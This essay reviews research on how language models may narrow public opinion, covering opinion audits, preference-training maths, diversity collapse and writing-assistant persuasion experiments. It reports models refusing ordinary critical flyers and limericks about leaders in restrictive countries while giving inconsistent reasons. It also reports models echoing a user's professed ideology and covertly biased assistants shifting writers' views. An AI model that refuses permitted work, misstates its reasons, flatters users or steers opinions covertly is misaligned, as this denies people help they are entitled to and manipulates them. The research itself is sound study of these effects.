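*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) summarises the result as showing that models came closest to liberal, educated and Western people. A study by Esin Durmus and colleagues found that models aligned less with countries of the Global South than with Western ones. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* adds that the tilt towards liberal, educated and wealthy opinion is strongest in models tuned with human feedback, which suggests that post-training is a source of the tilt in addition to the web.

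Reward models, which score candidate answers in place of human judges during post-training, show a different pattern. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) audited seven open reward models, all from 2023, partly on the same Pew data. They were closest to people from the American South with less formal education. People on incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

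If tuned models simply took on the opinions of their reward models, they should move towards the views of less educated Southerners, the opposite of what the earlier audits found. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the seven reward models ranked income groups similarly (a correlation of 0.91) but education groups much less so (0.42), so the education finding depends more on which model one picks. Yang's method may also contribute, because it converts a reward model's scores into shares of opinion, and when the scores for all the options are close together, the shares come out nearly even. A group that disagrees internally will then look close to the model, and a group with strong common convictions will look distant, whichever options the model scores highest.

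Other studies use people's judgments of models' answers instead of comparisons with polls. Shimabukuro (2026), in an article written with ChatGPT's help, describes a 2025 study in which 10,007 Americans made 180,126 comparisons of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. They saw nearly all the models as leaning left, though less so when the researchers had told the model to be neutral. The study measures how readers perceive the answers, and readers may call an answer left-wing because they are further right themselves.

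Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left* reports a *Financial Times* test in which chatbots discussed 61 topics with simulated users. On average, the chatbots steered committed partisans on both sides away from extreme beliefs. If real conversations have the same effect, views at both ends of the political spectrum would be among those that lose support.

Three audits of language models on climate change are more consistent than they first seem. *AI and Climate Change Discourse*, by Locatelli, Dutenhefner and colleagues, compared models with the People's Climate Vote 2024, an international survey, and found no significant tilt towards any demographic group. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, by Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), compared six models with 978 American respondents and found that the models understated how much public opinion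 varies. A model that understates the differences between groups may well be no closer to one than to another. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) covers 31 models and finds no systematic link between environmentally minded answers and a model's origin or size, but finds that models shift towards whatever ideology the user professes. A person with an unusual view on climate may therefore get a good deal of agreement from a model if they mention the view first.

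### When the popular view is the scarce one

If models resemble educated liberals, they may make the majority feel outnumbered. Suppose 60 of the town's 100 adults favour the death penalty, but a model's default answer presents opposition as the mainstream view. The 60 supporters might then wrongly conclude that they are outnumbered. Noelle-Neumann's theory allows for this, since it holds that people respond to the majority they perceive.

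The hypothesis still stands after this objection, but it is harder to apply. We can no longer tell from a poll whom a model would silence. For each issue, researchers would have to compare the share of a specific population that holds a position with the place of that position in the model's default answer. The model would accelerate a spiral only where the side it disfavours was already going quiet. If opponents of the death penalty had been falling silent in this town, a model that favoured their position would slow the spiral.

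Part of the liberal and educated lean may also come from accuracy. Survey questions about vaccines or the climate mix facts with values, and a model that gets the facts right will look closer to whichever group knows them best. Someone who learns from a chatbot that a vaccine is safe won't necessarily conclude that everyone else thinks so, and users who regard chatbots as left-leaning have a reason not to.

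### The advantage of what already exists

Language models can favour existing arrangements, whether or not most people support them. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović (2026) measured this tendency in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*. According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), they wrote 24 policy dilemmas, each a trade-off between an environmental goal and another concern such as animal welfare. In one, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The researchers varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% and presented each version both as a new plan and as a policy already in force, giving 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots.

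The chatbots advised going ahead about 70% of the time when the policy already existed and about 34% when the same trade-off was new. ScholarPeer gives an odds ratio of 7.5. The two percentages imply a ratio of about 4.5, and the larger figure probably comes from a statistical model that compares the two versions of each dilemma. Only 6.2% of the variation depended on which chatbot was answering.

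How often a position appears in the training text cannot explain this result, because the position is the same in both framings. The chatbots responded to the statement that a policy was in force. They may have picked up a general habit from human writing, since people also tend to demand more evidence for a change than for carrying on. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* describes experiments in which models preferred inaction more strongly than people did and leaned towards answering "no". Either habit could also explain the result, because it would lead a chatbot to tell the staffer not to start pausing the turbines and, if pausing were already policy, not to repeal it.

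Whatever the cause, the bias favors whichever side won the last policy debate. Campaigners for a new policy usually start as a minority, so it would often work against them, but it would also work against a majority trying to repeal an unpopular law. The bias depended on the subject, and ScholarPeer reports no clear sign of it in advice on recipes or home heating.

Recommendations for cars show a time lag as well. In the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), Wynes explains that models recommend electric vehicles more often to users in Norway than to users in Canada, in line with actual sales. In both countries, however, they recommend them less often than people buy them. One plausible reason is that training text describes the years before a model's release. A position gaining support quickly would then look rarer in a model's answers than it is. Noelle-Neumann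 thought that where people expect opinion to move mattered most to whether they speak.

Critics also object to how models frame problems. *Silenced by design* (2026), a study of text that models write about the climate crisis, concludes that they often reproduce the dominant perspectives of the Global North and marginalize justice-oriented voices. In an earlier study of four chatbots, described by its researchers in UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*, nearly all the answers omitted the term "environmental justice". The chatbots also blamed governments far more often than businesses, and avoided proposals such as rethinking endless economic growth.

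These omissions are consistent with the first premise but don't establish it. The term may be just as rare in people's written answers to general questions about the environment, in which case the chatbots are matching public discourse. If it is common in those answers, the omissions more likely come from post-training.

Models may also withhold help from critics of governments. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, put seven kinds of request to ten commercial models in March 2026. The targets were leaders and institutions in five places that punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The researchers wrote in English from an Australian address, so no local law applied to the user. The models refused to write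 a critical protest flyer or limerick 14% of the time when the target was in a permissive place and 34% when it was in a restrictive one.

When the researchers asked for opinions, refusal rates did not differ significantly between the two groups. But the models that answered were more likely to advise against joining protests in the restrictive places, often because of the danger to protesters. Concern for safety could also account for some refusals to write flyers, but it does not explain refusals to write limericks well. The Board could not determine the cause and lists training data, later tuning and deliberate restrictions as possibilities. Too little criticism in the training text is unlikely to be the whole cause, since English-language writing contains plenty of criticism of the Chinese and Saudi governments. The models' stated reasons are also unreliable, since some models cited a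 general policy against criticising named leaders and then wrote the flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles.

The effect on a critic is close to the reverse of what Noelle-Neumann called the articulation function, by which media give people words to express their views. If a model refuses to write a flyer against the Saudi crown prince for someone in Brisbane, but drafts one for a critic of the British king, the person in Brisbane has to find the words without its help.

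## How training narrows a model's answers

If models overrepresent the positions people voice most, the most likely cause is preference training, the part of post-training that uses raters' choices between answers, because pretraining penalises a model for exaggerating the frequencies in its text. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) calculates how strongly preference training should in theory favour a majority. With the settings developers usually choose, a modest majority among raters becomes near-unanimity in the model's answers.

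### From a 60% majority to 98%

Suppose raters compare two answers on whether to raise the minimum wage, A in favour and B against, and a share p of them choose A. Developers first fit a reward model, which gives the answers scores r(A) and r(B). The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that raters choose A with probability e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)). The fit is best when this probability equals p. If 60% of raters choose A, A's score exceeds B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At this stage, the scores still predict the raters' 60/40 split.

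Developers then adjust the language model to maximize its average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over all answers y of π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where π_ref(y) is the probability of answer y before preference training and π(y) is its probability afterwards. A large β keeps the model close to where it started.

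*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the calculus for finding the best π. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no further gain, and ln π(y) equals ln π_ref(y) + r(y)/β, plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials makes π(y) proportional to π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β). Since e^r(A) and e^r(B) stand in the ratio p to 1 − p, this gives the result of Slocum and colleagues:

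π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β)

where p is the share of people who prefer y. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that skips the separate reward model, has the same optimum.

If a model starts out equally likely to give answers A and B, and raters prefer A 60% of the time, then at β = 1 it gives A 60% of the time. But according to Slocum and colleagues, developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, the odds for A are (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives A 98.3% of the time. If it already leaned 70/30 towards A after pretraining, the odds rise to about 135 to 1, or 99.3%. At β = 0.01, the exponent is 100 and B would practically never appear.

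The raters' split matters far more here than the lean a model inherits from its training text. A model that started 70/30 against A would still give A 96% of the time. The inherited lean decides the outcome only when raters are almost evenly divided. If 52% of them prefer A, a model that started level gives A 69% of the time, and one that started 70/30 against it gives A 49% of the time. So preference training magnifies the majority view among the raters, which may differ from the majority view on the web.

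### What the formula assumes

The formula describes the endpoint of training, where the model's answers score as high as the penalty allows. Developers may stop before that point, and they estimate the scores from a limited number of comparisons, so a real model's answers may be less lopsided. The derivation also assumes a single set of scores can describe the raters' choices. With more than two answers, that assumption can fail, because no set of scores fits a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

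The share p is the proportion of raters who chose an answer, and they may have chosen it because it was clearer or longer. In one widely used set of preference data, raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons, and Slocum and colleagues cite research attributing much of this to random error. Where disagreement is error, magnifying the majority improves the answers, as taking a vote would. If 20% of raters pick the wrong dose of a medicine, a chatbot should not recommend that dose 20% of the time. But the scores don't distinguish a mistake about a dose from a minority position on the minimum wage, so the same training suppresses both.

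The assumption that matters most for the spiral of silence is that each candidate answer takes one side. Suppose a third answer sets out both sides, and 50% of raters like it best, against 30% for A and 20% for B. If the model starts out equally likely to give each answer and β = 0.1, it ends up giving the balanced answer 99.4% of the time. Its answers are then almost identical, but each contains both positions. The formula predicts uniform answers, but whether they leave out minority positions depends on which kind of answer raters prefer.

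### A remedy and its cost

Slocum and colleagues blame the magnification on the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average score creates the pressure, and that the penalty only resists it. The formula supports the second explanation, since the answers become more lopsided as the penalty gets weaker, and with no penalty the model would always give the higher-scoring answer. Slocum and colleagues do have a narrower point, which is that strengthening the penalty by raising β makes the answers more varied but also pulls the model back towards its habits before preference training, including the bad ones.

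Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, splits the penalty in two. One setting, α, rewards variety, and β now only discourages answers that were unlikely under the earlier model. The optimum becomes proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α). With α = 1 and β still at 0.1, if 60% of raters prefer A and the earlier model gave A 70% of the time, the optimal model gives A 62% of the time, close to the raters' split.

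The researchers did not find α = 1 practical, because quality falls as α rises. Their maths tests used values of α only up to 1.2β, where a model with an even start and a 60/40 split would still give answer A about 97% of the time. Even at that setting, the share of easy school maths problems solved on the first attempt fell from 34% to 22%. The extra variety helped only when a model could make many attempts at a hard problem. With 128 attempts, a model trained at α = 1.1β solved 58% of the hard school problems, compared with 49% for the ordinary model.

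They also had models respond 32 times to each of 60 political statements. At α = 2β, the responses to a given statement ranged more widely between agreement and disagreement, and the text stayed coherent. Sampling an ordinary model's words more randomly gave a similar spread, but the text broke down into fragments. The formula still turns a 60/40 split into 88/12 at this setting, so the remedy reduces the majority's advantage without removing it. It also reproduces the opinions of the people who rated the answers, who may not resemble the users.

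Developers could instead fit a separate reward model for each group of raters and train for whichever group is worst served. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, tested one such method, MaxMin-RLHF, on film reviews, where most raters liked positive reviews and a minority liked short ones. The minority came close to parity only once it made up about 20% of the raters, because a smaller group supplies too few comparisons for a reliable reward model. Their own version pools the data to learn what the groups have in common, and raised win rates by up to 20%. Very small minorities would need such help most because they are the most likely to fall silent.

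### Narrowing before preference training

Preference training is not the only stage that makes answers more alike. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers release a copy after each stage of post-training. The researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

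One version, Think, first learned to imitate about 2.3 million worked answers from two other models. That imitation stage removed 62% of the original variety, and DPO removed only another 4 percentage points. Another version, Instruct, learned from a broader mix of sources and lost 38% during imitation and another 23 points during DPO. Both ended with between 34% and 38% of the original variety, while versions that skipped both stages kept 93%. The preference formula can therefore explain only part of the narrowing, since a model trained to copy two others also inherits their omissions.

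The losses were steepest on contested values, where they matter most for public opinion. Think lost 78% of its variety on PRISM, a set of prompts about such values. Its answers still contradicted one another, unlike Instruct's, but Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected several real viewpoints or mere inconsistency. A fall in measured variety does not prove that a position has disappeared.

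### Whether other viewpoints can still be elicited

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) uses "default collapse" to describe a model whose ordinary answers concentrate on one perspective and rarely express alternatives. Its experiments, from October 2026, tested whether default collapse comes with a loss of "steerability", the ability to adopt a viewpoint on instruction.

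Researchers used questions about everyday decisions, each offering two actions that express opposite ends of a cultural value, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six such values, they trained one copy of a model towards each end and tested the copies repeatedly during training. They did this with GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4.

Early in the first pass through the training data, the models' default answers had already collapsed to the trained side on nearly all the test questions. This included questions about work and family, which the researchers had kept out of training, and it happened even when the original model leaned the other way. Steerability started high but fell until the models mostly gave the trained answer whichever side the researchers asked for. The same pattern appeared with imitation, DPO and reinforcement learning from a reward model. With the last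 two, a weaker penalty made it worse.

A model that fails to take the other side may be refusing, or it may no longer recognise which answer expresses that side. To find out, Dierking and colleagues described a viewpoint and asked the model which of two answers matched it. In most cases where steering failed, the model also failed to recognise the matching answer. They then trained the collapsed Llama-3.1 copies a little more, using only these recognition questions. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, while the default answers stayed mostly the same. The recognition and steering tasks had similar wording, so practice with that kind of prompt may explain part of the recovery.

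This test was deliberately extreme, because every training example pushed the same way except in some runs where the researchers flipped a share of the labels. Commercial developers train for many goals at once, and in *Advising or Convincing?* their models could still argue whichever side the researchers assigned. Even in the October experiments, models lost the ability to express opposing views more slowly in free text, where some copies that would no longer pick the opposing option could still argue for it. So default collapse probably affects far more users than an inability to express other views.

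The same researchers also propose letting a developer specify how often each perspective should appear by default, then penalising the model during training for departing from that mix. In two small trials, this moved the answers closer to the target while the model still improved on its main goal. The developer would have to decide whose distribution of opinion to copy, and there is no obvious choice for a chatbot with users in a hundred countries.

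### Omitting a position, hedging it, or stating it on request

Default collapse can take several forms, which leave readers with quite different impressions of the opinion climate. If the default answer omits a position, readers may think it is rare or not know it exists. If the answer hedges by setting the position beside its rivals or stating it mildly, readers learn that some people hold it, but perhaps not how many do or what its best arguments are. If the model states the position only on request, people who already hold it can get help putting it into words, but people who don't think to ask still see the default answer.

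A model's answers can become less varied without leaving out viewpoints, because each answer may present several. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) asked versions of Llama 2 the same 434 contested yes-or-no questions, five times each. The version without post-training averaged 37 words per answer and mostly said yes or no. The chat version averaged 412 words, gave much more similar answers from one attempt to the next, and presented both sides far more often. The researchers concluded that post-training mostly removed irrelevant and unhelpful material and combined into one answer what the earlier model had spread over several.

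This is the main evidence against reading uniform answers as a loss of viewpoints, and it fits the case where raters prefer the balanced answer. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and another model, GPT-4, judged which answers counted as covering both sides. The questions were also yes-or-no, and an answer that gives both sides can still miss a third position or the unusual reasons some people have for saying yes.

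An answer can look neutral while leaving out many views. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) describes a benchmark by Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues that scores how many of the views within the range of acceptable public opinion an answer includes. Answers that seemed more politically neutral tended to include fewer of these views, though the correlation was moderate. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) judges an answer by whether people on opposing sides approve of it, because a refusal shows no slant but may satisfy neither side.

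All such scores require a list of the views an answer should contain. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a score therefore depends on who proposed those views and who judged them defensible. Comparing models' answers with people's answers to the same question requires no list in advance, but the choice of people then matters just as much.

### Model essays on 195 newspaper debates

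In *Argument Collapse* (June 2026), Kim, Chang and colleagues made such a comparison. Most of their human essays came from Room for Debate, a New York Times feature that ended in 2018, in which several invited writers answered one contested question in a few hundred words. They used 1,039 essays from 195 of these debates and 448 longer essays from 61 forums in the magazine Boston Review. Five models, from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax families, wrote 16,661 essays on the Times questions.

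Another model extracted each essay's main argument and judged whether two essays in the same debate made substantially the same argument. The researchers called an argument unique if no other essay in its group matched it. When the models received only the question, 3.4% of their main arguments were unique, compared with 65.3% of the human ones. In the Boston Review forums, the figures were 18.4% for the models and 78.6% for the humans.

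One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued that people should keep up the hygiene that prevents disease but stop anxiously pursuing sterility. Two of the nine human writers said much the same. Others wrote that ideas of hygiene differ between cultures, that religious purification is a search for the sacred, or that advertisers had exploited social anxieties. As in this debate, the models' shared argument was usually a sensible one that some people also make. Across all the Times debates, 77% of the models' main arguments overlapped with at least one human argument.

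The gap between 3.4% and 65.3% probably overstates how much less varied models are than the public. Each model wrote as many essays on a question as there were human writers, but Kim and colleagues kept only one representative argument per model. This removed the models' unusual arguments but kept every human writer's argument. The figure therefore measures how similar the typical answers of five products are. That is relevant to someone who asks a chatbot once, but we can't infer much from it about the range a single model produces over thousands of conversations.

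The human baseline has the opposite bias, because editors commissioned these writers, many of them specialists, and presumably looked for people who would disagree in interesting ways. Five readers chosen at random would probably have repeated one another more often. A fairer baseline for public opinion would be essays that ordinary people write without help.

The use of models as judges is a smaller worry. Two human annotators checked 100 pairs of arguments, and the judge agreed with each annotator 93% of the time on whether a pair overlapped substantially. The judge may still match general statements more readily than specific ones, which would count against the models because their essays are more general. The models' memory of the old debates doesn't explain the result either. In the six most recent Boston Review forums, from May 2025 to February 2026, 84.0% of human arguments were unique,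 compared with 35.6% of the models'.

#### Milder stances

In the 97 Times debates with two clear sides, 76.1% of human essays took a strong stance for or against, compared with 63.4% of model essays. Only 9.4% of model essays were neutral, against 7.2% of human essays, so the models usually took a side but argued it more mildly. The gap is uncertain, because one researcher's hand labels for 20 essays matched the judge's only 70% of the time.

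The models also supported the proposition more often than people did, 56.1% against 49.7%, but both sides still appeared. The study thus found a much greater loss of arguments than of positions. Losing arguments could still weaken what Noelle-Neumann called the articulation function, the supply of ready arguments for a view.

#### Asking for variety

The researchers then asked each model to write a set of essays on a question that were as different from one another as possible. The share of unique arguments rose to 45% for GPT and 82% for Gemini, with the other three in between, and support for the propositions fell to 49.6%, almost the same as the human figure. The share of strong stances rose only to 66.4%.

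But a model could produce different arguments without producing the ones people had made. Each model produced between 50% and 55% of the distinct human arguments, and all five together produced 73.9%. Together, they produced 98.1% of the arguments that several writers had made and 67.8% of those that only one had made. Between 40% and 52% of each model's arguments matched none in the human essays. Some of these are surely arguments that other people would make, since only about five people wrote about each debate.

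This is the study's clearest sign that common arguments have an advantage even when a user asks for variety. The advantage is limited, since two-thirds of the one-off arguments did appear in at least one chatbot's answers. But to find them, a user would have had to ask five different chatbots for varied answers, and few people do that.

The supporting reasons narrowed too. The researchers found 16 debates in which people and models had made the same main argument, and compared the reasons they gave for it. Among the human reasons, 41.0% were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models' reasons. People tended to cite a specific case, such as flood defences before Hurricane Sandy, while models more often wrote that research indicates something, or that an institution should be independent. Asking for varied essays raised the models' share of unique reasons to 22.9%. Giving a model one writer's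 main argument, background and tone, then another's, raised it to 18.4%.

The researchers also found a link to preference training. They showed pairs of essays to six automatic evaluators, including reward models of the kind developers use to score answers. All six favoured essays whose argument appeared in other essays over essays with a unique argument, usually in 60% to 75% of debates, and only one result was weak enough to be due to chance. If developers train on such scores, the formula would magnify this mild preference for common arguments. The study did not train a model on these scores, so this explanation is plausible but not demonstrated.

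### Summaries of public deliberations

Officials and organisers sometimes collect thousands of written opinions and need a short summary of them. If a language model writes the summary, the opinions it includes are, in effect, the ones readers will believe exist. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on this task, using Americans' opinions on ten questions. Other models judged the summaries poorly, so the researchers built a small program to score, from 0 to 1, how well a summary captured a given opinion. They used assessments from 4,500 people, 3,600 for training the program and 900 for testing it. Each person had written down their own opinion before rating a summary.

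The researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, and asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the US. This is close to asking about the opinion climate, so the people who answered yes are the ones spiral of silence theory predicts will go quiet. All 18 models represented these people's opinions less well than everyone else's. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. A gap of 0.08 is about as large as the difference between the best and worst models on this measure.

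The people who felt outnumbered and the people with unusual opinions were largely different groups. The researchers also used a program to pick out opinions whose content was unlike the rest, and of all the people in the two groups, fewer than 10% were in both. Models also represented the unusual opinions less well, by 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. For randomly chosen groups of the same size, the gap was 0.001 or 0.002.

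People who felt outnumbered often wrote that they were unsure, and vague opinions are hard to summarize, which could explain part of their disadvantage. The judging program's scores also have a correlation of only about 0.48 with human ratings, though random errors alone would not favour one group. The comparison covers only models, so it can't show whether a human clerk would treat minorities better. Any short summary has to leave something out, and a fair one would presumably give less space to opinions that fewer people hold.

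Still, the study tests the second premise more directly than the essays do, because the researchers knew exactly what text the models were given. The summaries understated the opinions of people who already thought they were alone in holding them. The effect was small in each summary, and would grow only if someone summarised the summaries, or if participants read them and concluded that few others agreed with them.

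### Chatbots compared with web search

A narrow answer matters less if the sources people used before were just as narrow. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) compared answers from 27 language models with web search results on 155 topics, from nuclear weapons and democracy to K-pop. They asked each model about each topic in 200 different ways, split the answers into about 70 million claims, and grouped claims with the same meaning.

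They then calculated how many equally common claims would give the same variety, a measure ecologists use for species. Ten equally common claims count as 10. If one of the ten makes up 91% of the total and the others 1% each, they count as about 1.6.

Every system produced less varied claims than the top 40 Google results for the same topic. OpenAI's GPT-5 came closest, averaging 2,621 against 3,110 for search. That makes search 18.7% more varied than GPT-5, or GPT-5 15.7% less varied than search. The University of Copenhagen's announcement of the study, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), incorrectly describes GPT-5 as 18.7% less varied. The researchers treat the gap as a minimum because search started with a smaller sample, and their method reduces larger samples to make them comparable.

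These totals describe what many people would see collectively. One person reads a single answer, or perhaps three search results, and the study does not compare the variety within each. Claims about K-pop are also not positions on a moral issue, so a gap in the variety of claims need not mean a gap in the variety of opinions. The researchers did not check which claims were true, so the measured variety includes any false ones.

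Giving the models search results made their answers substantially more varied, by about 660 from a base of 940. The gain was larger for topics connected with the US and some other large countries, probably because the researchers searched from the US. Smaller models gave more varied answers than larger ones. In five of eight countries, claims about country-specific topics matched the English Wikipedia better than the local-language one, and in none did they clearly match the local-language one better. Wright and colleagues asked their questions in English, so they may have found less local knowledge than a local user would.

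The variety of models' answers rose with release date between late 2022 and 2025 in every model family except Qwen, with the largest jumps for Google's Gemma 3 and for GPT-5. This counts against the idea that each generation of models is narrower than the last. If the trend has continued, today's models may have closed some or all of the gap. But even while every model improves, what people read overall can become narrower if they replace search with a chatbot that is still less varied.

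## How writing with a biased assistant changes opinions

Narrow answers affect public opinion only if readers react to them. Researchers have mostly studied one reaction, opinion shift, by asking people what they think after they use a model. This doesn't measure self-silencing.

### Two assistants with opposite opinions

In the founding experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote alone. The rest had an assistant powered by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which suggested how their text might continue when they paused. They could accept a suggestion word by word with the tab key. The researchers had secretly instructed GPT-3 to explain why social media is good for society (508 people) or bad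 for it (491 people).

Another 500 people then judged the opinion expressed in each of the 9,223 sentences. The control group argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that it is good, and writers with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. These ratios come from a logistic regression, so they probably compare odds. If they do, the favourable assistant raised the share of favourable sentences from 28% to about 44%, rather than doubling it to 56%.

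The writers' opinions also moved, though less than their text. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Jakesch and colleagues measured the effect as d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. It was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. Researchers usually call effects of this size small.

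Paid participants pressing the tab key to finish sooner could explain only part of the result. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, and accepted the assistant's wording in full for only 11.5%. The assistant had the most influence on the text of people who finished in under 160 seconds, but its influence was still about half as strong among those who took four to six minutes.

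Few participants noticed that the assistant was one-sided, although 86% of the full sentences it suggested supported its assigned side. Of the participants who agreed with the assistant, 10% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. More than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced.

Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions before the task, because they feared that people would feel bound by their first answer. They asked afterwards what participants had thought beforehand, and even these recollections had shifted towards the assistant's side. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups sound, but it cannot show which individuals changed their minds. The control group had no assistant, but this matters little here because the mere presence of an assistant could not have pushed people in opposite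 directions.

### Standardized tests, the death penalty and fracking

The researchers chose social media as a topic partly because few people have entrenched views on it. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, reports two preregistered experiments on more contested topics with 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both in detail.

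In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardized testing in schools. Some wrote alone, and some had a GPT-3.5 assistant that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of the tests. Others read a list of the assistant's arguments and then wrote without it. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to disguise the study's purpose. On a five-point scale, people who had the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. The list of arguments had a weaker effect. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of people with the assistant who accepted none of its words.

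The other experiment measured people's opinions before they wrote, which Jakesch and colleagues had not done. The researchers surveyed 1,097 people weeks in advance, then assigned each person to write about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. An assistant running on GPT-4 pushed a liberal or a conservative position, depending on the topic. Its users' opinions moved towards that position, while the control group's did not change.

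Here too, most people failed to see the bias. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. An assistant can sway people on topics they probably already had an opinion about, including the death penalty, which has the moral component that Noelle-Neumann thought a spiral of silence needs.

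### Why writing might change the writer's mind

The assistant may have changed writers' opinions by showing them arguments they had not considered. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because persuasion by argument should build up gradually, and their participants' text leaned towards the assistant's view from the first sentence. But a suggestion appeared about a second and a half after a writer paused, early enough to change the first sentence. The standardized testing experiment is a better test. Reading a list of the arguments changed opinions less than writing with the assistant did, which suggests that information was not all that mattered. However, people read the list only once, before writing, whereas the suggestions appeared just when a writer was looking for something to say.

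Talking with a chatbot does not always persuade people more than reading its text. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025), 200 people in Israel considered five policy questions, such as whether to tax fatty food. Some read a paragraph on each question by a GPT-4 bot or by another person, and others discussed the questions with a bot or a person on the messaging app Telegram. People changed 18.4% of their yes-or-no answers after reading the bot's paragraphs and 19.2% after talking to it. Each group had only 50 people, so the study could have missed a modest advantage for conversation. If the result holds, the extra effect of a writing assistant over reading alone probably comes from the act of writing.

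Social pressure is another possible explanation. People often treat computers like people, so a writer might go along with an assistant out of politeness or a wish for approval. Participants did respect the assistant, and even among those it contradicted, only 15% said it lacked knowledge or expertise. But Jakesch and colleagues had presented it as a tool, without a name or personality, and participants' comments did not suggest that they felt obliged to agree. Of all the explanations, this one is closest to Noelle-Neumann's fear of isolation, and it has the least support.

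The writers may also have inferred their opinions from their own words, which psychologists call self-perception. Someone without a firm view notices that they have just argued for standardized tests and concludes that they must favour them. In Dolan's report, Williams-Ceci gives two related explanations. People may adjust their opinion to fit what they have written because the mismatch is uncomfortable, or the arguments they have just worked on may come to mind more easily when they answer a survey. Jakesch and colleagues found that the assistant had more influence on people who accepted many suggestions, which fits these explanations. But people who already agreed with the assistant also accepted more suggestions, so the pattern does not prove that accepting text changed anyone's mind.

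This explanation is harder to apply to the 30% who accepted no text, unless they put the assistant's ideas into their own words. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) found evidence that writers do this. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a one-sided assistant, replaying each session to prompt their memory, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Writers often read a suggestion before working out what they wanted to say, then decided whether they agreed with it and built on it. Subjects the assistant raised were more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly.

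These writers felt in full control because they could always edit or reject a suggestion. But rejecting a suggestion does not bring back the thought it interrupted. Someone about to describe how social media helped them find old friends may read a suggestion about bullying and sincerely write about that instead. This goes beyond Noelle-Neumann's articulation function, because the assistant can supply the view as well as the words.

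None of the experiments isolates a single cause. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that hers were not designed to, and that knowing the cause would make it easier to find a remedy.

### Whether warnings help

In the experiment with four topics, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before the writing task and told others about it afterwards. Neither reduced the shift in opinions. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying that "nothing helped".

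Warnings have worked better in conversations. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to a model instructed to change their minds, about housing in one and about one of fifteen political questions in the other. Some participants first read a short warning that models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in opinion by about 48%. Adding which side the model would argue made no significant difference.

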